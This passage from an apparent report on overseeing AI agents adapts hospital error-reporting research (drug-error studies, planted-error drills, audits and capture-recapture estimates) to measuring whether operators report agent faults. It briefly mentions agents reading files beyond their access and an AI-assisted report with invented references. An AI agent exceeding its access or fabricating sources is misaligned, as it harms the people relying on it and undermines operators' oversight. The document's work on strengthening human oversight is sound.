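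These groups were making a decision together, not supervising an agent, but a company should still be careful about having a chatbot collect operators' worries and present them to a manager. If software groups or summarizes reports, it should show how many people wrote them and quote those people directly, so that the manager can't dismiss the reports as something the AI said.

### What a team lead could try

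The practices below adapt these findings to teams that run agents. Nobody has tested them in that setting, and the examples are invented.

| Practice | Example | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Invite objections just before a risky step | Before giving the agent more access, the lead asks the operator, "What would make you stop this?" | The surgeon's script in Barzallo Salazar and colleagues |
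| Explain what to expect | "Today it will clear files older than 90 days. It might pick up another team's. Any concerns?" | The surgical briefing in Tschan and colleagues |
| Ask for surprises every day | "What did the agent do today that surprised you?" | Surveys of managers' openness by Detert and Burris |
| Meet each operator regularly | "What makes it hard to check the agent properly?" | The Sandoz trial by Castro and colleagues |
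| Rehearse warnings together | An operator practices going from a question to a pause, and the lead practices responding | Mixed results from training in medicine |

Asking operators what surprised them is probably better than asking "Any problems?" Operators can report a surprise without proof that anything is wrong and without accusing whoever set up the agent. The question also implies that something unusual happened, so answering doesn't feel like interrupting. The lead could answer first, ideally with something they missed or misunderstood.

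A team may no longer be surprised by something the agent does every week, so its answers to the question can leave that behavior out. Occasionally inviting an operator from another team, or asking a new hire, should help.

Spending five minutes a day with a team of eight uses 40 minutes of staff time, or more than three hours a week. Managers at Sandoz held far fewer meetings than the company had asked for, so a short question in an existing meeting is more likely to last than a new weekly appointment with everyone. Contractors who don't attend that meeting need someone to ask them separately.

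Public thanks might encourage people to answer. In another part of her dissertation, Fernandez Castro found that a public award for supportive colleagues made employees at financial institutions about 13% more willing to help one another. But sharing a useful tip is less risky than reporting a fault, and some operators won't want anyone to know they reported one, so the lead should ask before naming them.

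The trial's researchers also advise companies to test general lessons before adopting them. Most companies would struggle to test them with a survey. The Sandoz trial used 544 teams to detect a gain of 1.7 points, and with ten teams in each group the margin of error would be about four times as wide. A small company would learn more from tracking what happens to operators' answers, such as whether anyone investigated a surprise that an operator mentioned.

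## How to tell a safe deployment from a silent one

A company that gets three reports about its agents in a month may have well-behaved agents or operators who keep quiet. Managers will be tempted to assume the agents are behaving well, and a team that hides problems will then look better than one that reports them.

### The nursing units with the most errors

Amy Edmondson encountered this ambiguity in hospitals before she studied the furniture maker. She expected well-led nursing units to make fewer drug errors, but found that they had more errors on record.

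Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a digest of Edmondson's 1996 paper, describes eight randomly chosen units in two urban teaching hospitals. For six months, investigators looked for drug errors by reading charts, visiting the units daily and collecting confidential reports from staff. They found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per thousand patient days. Edmondson separately surveyed 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists, and 159 replied. Investigators had found more errors in units that rated their nurse manager's coaching more highly (a correlation of 0.74). Another researcher, who hadn't seen either set of figures, ranked the units by how openly people discussed mistakes, and the ranking closely matched the error rates in all but one unit.

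Good managers probably don't cause drug errors, so Edmondson concluded that the figures partly reflected how willing people were to report errors. Her best evidence is that errors known only from voluntary reports had a correlation of 0.79 with coaching, compared with 0.31 for errors that also showed up in the charts. Harmful drug reactions that involved no mistake weren't linked to the survey ratings, which makes it less likely that the well-led units had sicker patients.

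With eight units, though, chance could explain the gap between 0.79 and 0.31. Edmondson also acknowledged that she couldn't separate the errors people made from the errors that were discovered. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001) adds that openness about errors can significantly reduce them in the long run, which is plausible, but Edmondson's study can't show it.

A much larger study also suggests that report counts are a poor guide to safety. *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015) used a national database of incident reports from 148 English hospital trusts. In 2011, a trust's reporting rate had almost no correlation with its death rate (−0.01). Reporting rates were somewhat higher where staff said their employer encouraged reporting (0.26) or told them what had changed as a result (0.20), and somewhat lower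 where staff said it punished people (−0.18).

These correlations are weak, and death rates are a crude measure of safety. The abstract also says that hospitals with more reports faced fewer legal claims, but the paper's tables show no detectable link between claims and total reports. Still, Howell and colleagues have good reason to advise against using reporting rates to judge a hospital's safety.

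An individual's reports are just as hard to interpret. In *Patient Safety Culture and Its Work-Related Predictors Among Hemodialysis Nurses*, a Saudi survey, nurses who had reported nothing were more likely to rate safety culture highly than nurses who had reported more than 21 events. *Perception of Patient Safety Culture Among Healthcare Practitioners in Dammam and Jeddah* describes the opposite pattern, in which staff who rated safety well reported more. Both findings could be right, since people who see many problems think less of their workplace, and people who trust their workplace report more of what they see.

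A company therefore needs several measures that go wrong in different ways.

| Measure | Tried elsewhere | Tried with AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Reports per thousand tasks, and the share that are near misses | Hospitals collect similar figures | Untested |
| Drills with planted errors | Hospital simulators | For noticing errors, not for reporting them |
| Comparison with an independent audit | Hospitals, disease registers, software inspection | On agents' logs, not on operators' reports |
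| Gap between what executives and operators say | Hospital staff surveys | Broad surveys, not matched within a company |
| Time from first notice to action | Security teams time parts of it | Untested |

### Reports per thousand tasks

Dividing reports by tasks adjusts for differences in agents' workloads. Suppose two teams each run 40,000 similar tasks in a month. One files 80 reports, or 2 per thousand tasks, and 60 of them describe near misses or oddities. The other files 4, or 0.1 per thousand, all describing errors that customers had already complained about.

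The second team is more worrying. Harmless slips usually outnumber harmful ones, and about 70% of the 5.9 million reports in the English database described incidents that did no harm. A team that reports no near misses is probably either failing to notice them or reporting only what it can't hide.

The share depends on the job, so that 70% isn't a target. Howell and colleagues found that hospital pharmacies were especially likely to report harmless incidents, while doctors were more likely than other staff to report deaths. A task is also a rough unit, since a ten-second refund and a day-long database move each count as one. Comparing a team with its own past is safer. A sharp drop after a new manager arrives, or after someone is reprimanded for an agent's mistake, matters more than the level itself.

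### Drills with planted errors

In a drill, the company knows how many problems there were because it planted them. Afterwards, a private questionnaire asks operators what they noticed. In this invented example, two teams look identical to anyone who counts only reports:

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors planted | 50 | 50 |
| Errors noticed | 35 (70%) | 15 (30%) |
| Errors reported | 14 | 14 |
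| Share of noticed errors reported | 40% | 93% |

Team B needs clearer logs or more time to read them. Team A mostly sees the problems but keeps quiet about them, so its manager should find out whether people are afraid to report or think it pointless. With 14 reports out of 35, the true share could plausibly be from about 26% to 56%, so a rise to 50% in the next drill might be due to chance.

Anesthesiologists in Erlangen, Germany, ran a drill much like this one. St.Pierre, Scholler and colleagues (2012), in *Äußern Assistenzärzte und Pflegekräfte sicherheitsrelevante Bedenken?*, secretly asked 18 senior doctors to make seven mistakes each while anesthetizing a simulated patient. The 41 junior doctors and 18 nurses assisting them knew these seniors from work but didn't know about the plan. Afterwards, the researchers asked everyone about each mistake, including whether they had noticed it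 and why they had said nothing.

Participants could remedy three of the mistakes, two of them potentially lethal drug orders, only by speaking up. They noticed 66% of these and mentioned 28% of the ones they noticed, so they said nothing about roughly four in five. The researchers' questions afterwards showed that participants hadn't noticed the mistake in 34% of all cases, and had noticed but kept quiet in about 48%.

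People could correct the other four mistakes, such as a closed oxygen valve, without speaking. When participants dealt with one of these, they did so silently 65% of the time. Operators may also silently fix an agent's errors, so the questionnaire needs to include the answer "I fixed it myself". Asking for reasons is less reliable, since 37% of the Erlangen participants couldn't say why they had kept quiet.

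People may also believe they noticed an error once they hear about it, so the questionnaire should ask what looked odd before it lists the planted errors.

Good test errors are hard to make. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test of AI reviewers that used 100 errors planted in research papers. The first errors were so basic that AI models found them easily, and making better ones required deleting information as well as inserting mistakes. A drill could likewise delete the record of a refund but keep the agent's claim that it went through. It should also include a few correct actions that look odd, because planted errors alone can't show how often people raise false alarms.

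Detection rates in these drills depend heavily on which errors the designers choose. In *A room of errors simulation to improve pharmacy operators' knowledge*, hospital pharmacy staff found 70% of the planted errors, and the paper cites rates from 52% to 79% in similar exercises. A company that scores 70% on its own drill therefore can't conclude that it is average.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, propose planting known errors in agents' output and responding to misses with a break, a change of task or retraining, but they haven't tested this. Dissanayake and colleagues planted errors in an agent's code, but they measured whether people fixed them, not whether anyone would have told a manager.

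### Whether to announce the drill

Companies already test staff with fake scam emails, usually without warning. According to Google's *On Fire Drills and Phishing Tests* (2024), employees feel that the security team is tricking them, and they send the team thousands of needless reports. Google would rather send an email that is clearly labeled as a drill and asks people to practice reporting it. Its claim that the tests damage trust is based on its own experience rather than a measurement, but companies that need operators to report problems should take it seriously.

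A fully announced exercise can't show whether people would notice a real problem. As a compromise, a company could announce the month in which it will plant errors, without saying what they are or exactly when they will appear. Operators would probably be more alert than usual, so the results would be closer to a best case.

The planted errors have to stay in test copies, where they can't affect customers. Operators also need a rule for real errors that appear during the drill, because they may assume that a deleted file is part of the exercise. The simplest rule is for operators to report every error they see and for the recipient to check each one against the list of planted ones.

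### What an independent audit finds

An auditor from outside the team can read the logs for a set of tasks, list the problems and count how many the operators reported. The US health department's inspector general used hospital records this way in the 2012 review mentioned earlier. HHS OIG's newer review, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, found that hospitals still missed about half of the cases. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that 49% of 266 cases were missed and another 16% were unclear, so the true share could be as high as 65%.

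A log audit can also show who caught which errors. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) covers three experiments run by a person and a team of AI agents. The person detected 12% of the subordinate agents' errors in two experiments and 26% in the third. But logs don't record what a person noticed and never mentioned, so a company also needs drills.

Auditors miss things too, and a method called capture-recapture can estimate how many. Ecologists use it to count fish by marking the fish in one catch, releasing them, and seeing what share of the next catch has marks.

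Suppose auditors find 60 problems, operators report 20 from the same tasks, and 12 are on both lists. Operators reported 12 of the auditors' 60, or 20%. If they also reported 20% of everything else, their 20 reports are a fifth of the total:

N = 60 × 20 / 12 = 100

Together the lists contain 60 + 20 − 12 = 68 different problems, so an estimated 32 are on neither list. This estimate is imprecise. Chapman's formula, which corrects for small counts, gives a total of (61 × 21 / 13) − 1, or about 98 problems, with a 95% range of roughly 69 to 126.

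Software engineers have long used capture-recapture to estimate how many defects a review missed, treating each inspector's findings as a catch. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) explains that false items inflate the estimate. If 5 of the operators' 20 reports were mistaken, the estimate should be 60 × 15 / 12 = 75, not 100. Someone therefore has to check the reports before calculating the estimate.

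### When both lists contain the obvious problems

The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that a problem on the auditors' list is no more likely than any other to be on the operators' list. That is rarely true, because obvious problems tend to be on both lists, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. *Completeness of hepatitis, brucellosis, syphilis, measles and HIV/AIDS surveillance in Izmir, Turkey* raises the same concern about disease registers, since doctors are more likely to report severe cases.

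In this invented example, half of the 100 real problems are obvious, and both groups are better at catching those:

| | Obvious | Subtle | All together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real problems | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Auditors find | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Operators report | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| On both lists | 12 | 2 | 14 |
| Estimated total | 50 | 50 | 86 |

If the company pooled all the problems, it would estimate a total of 86 and conclude that both groups had missed 20, when they had missed 34. Estimating each kind separately gives the right answer here, but only because the groups are independent within each kind. The estimate for subtle problems is also fragile, because only two of them appear on both lists and one more or fewer would change it drastically.

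The lists can also depend on each other for administrative reasons. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* gives an example from Norway, where a doctor who examines someone killed at work may record the death as work-related because the police and labor inspectors already know about it. Something similar would happen if an auditor of AI agents started from the operators' reports. All 20 reported incidents would be on both lists, the estimate would be 60 × 20 / 20 = 60, and the company would conclude that the lists included every incident. Auditors should finish their list before they see any reports.

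A third list helps, because nobody can check from two lists alone whether they are independent. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* strongly recommends using at least three. For agents, the third could be complaints from customers and other outsiders, who sometimes catch what everyone inside missed. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes an A$440,000 report that the consulting firm Deloitte wrote with the help of AI for an Australian government department. After publication, an academic outside the firm spotted invented references in the report.

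The closest test with agents is Theodoro's *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026), which estimated how many of an agent's actions were missing from every log. On a working test system, the 95% range contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs, after Theodoro excluded 23 faulty ones. Theodoro then simulated logs that lost a fifth more of the actions that the remaining record couldn't show. The range contained the true number only 19% of the time, yet was barely wider than before. A company therefore can't tell from the estimate whether to trust it, and has to check how it compiled the lists of recorded actions.

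### What executives believe, and how long a warning takes

WRITER's survey found executives more confident than employees about reporting, but the two groups may have worked for different companies. A company can avoid this problem by asking all its staff the same question, such as "Could you report an agent problem here without it hurting you?", and comparing executives' answers with operators'. *Exploring the safety reporting culture among healthcare practitioners in Saudi hospitals* found a similar gap, with managers and quality staff giving more favorable answers about handling mistakes than healthcare assistants and paramedics did.

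A wide gap suggests that executives shouldn't rely on their own impression, though it doesn't prove that anyone is withholding a report. The survey also needs to include contractors, who are among the people with the least protection.

Companies often time their response from the moment a report arrives, which hides any delay before it. Suppose an operator notices on Monday at 10:00 that an agent is reading files it shouldn't, but doesn't report it until Wednesday at 15:00. The recipient removes the agent's access at 16:00. The company would record a response time of one hour, but the agent kept its access for 54 hours after the operator noticed. The report form, and the questionnaire in a drill, could ask when the operator first saw the problem. Google suggests recording the time to the first report and to the first escalation in its email drills. The figures must also include reports that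 nobody has acted on yet, or the average will leave out the slowest cases.

### How people game the numbers

Mitchell and colleagues warn that measures of oversight are subject to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being useful once people treat it as a target. Report quotas are the clearest case, because a company that requires two reports a month from every operator will get them whether its agents behave well or badly. Operators will split one fault into several reports or save an odd log entry for a slow month, and the person who sorts the reports will have less time for the serious ones. Rewarding teams for having no incidents is worse, because it gives them a reason to keep quiet.

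The other measures are easy to game as well:

- A team can raise its share of near misses by describing real harm as harmless.
- A manager who picks the planted errors can choose easy ones, and operators can warn each other about them.
- Auditors find fewer problems under a narrow definition. In 46% of the harm events that hospitals failed to record, staff hadn't considered the event to be harm.
- Executives can narrow the survey gap by guessing what operators will say.
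- Recipients can shorten response times by closing reports before they fix anything.

Someone outside the team should therefore choose the planted errors and define what counts as a problem before the audit starts. It also helps to read the measures together. If the reporting rate doubles but operators report no more of the planted errors than before, the extra reports are probably just paperwork and not a sign that operators have become more open.

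### When measuring makes people quieter

A drill can also frighten the people it is supposed to help. Mitchell and colleagues write that monitoring how well people oversee agents is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a company could reuse the data in performance reviews. Operators who suspect this, and who noticed an error but kept quiet, have a reason to say on the questionnaire that they never saw it.

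If operators deny having seen errors they didn't report, the company would underestimate how many they noticed and overestimate the share they reported. Suppose Team A's operators noticed 35 errors and reported 14, but denied having seen 10 of the rest. The company would calculate that they had noticed 50% of all errors and reported 56% of the ones they noticed. It might then buy the team a better display, even though the team's main problem is fear.

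An outside firm could collect the answers and give managers only team totals, combining small teams so that nobody can work out who said what. The company should also promise in writing not to use anyone's drill results in reviews or contract decisions.

Managers then have to act on what they learn. Edmondson told Harvard Magazine that an insincere invitation to take part "can close the door even more powerfully than out-and-out authoritarianism". A company would do better not to ask operators whether they feel safe to report than to ask every quarter and change nothing when they say no.
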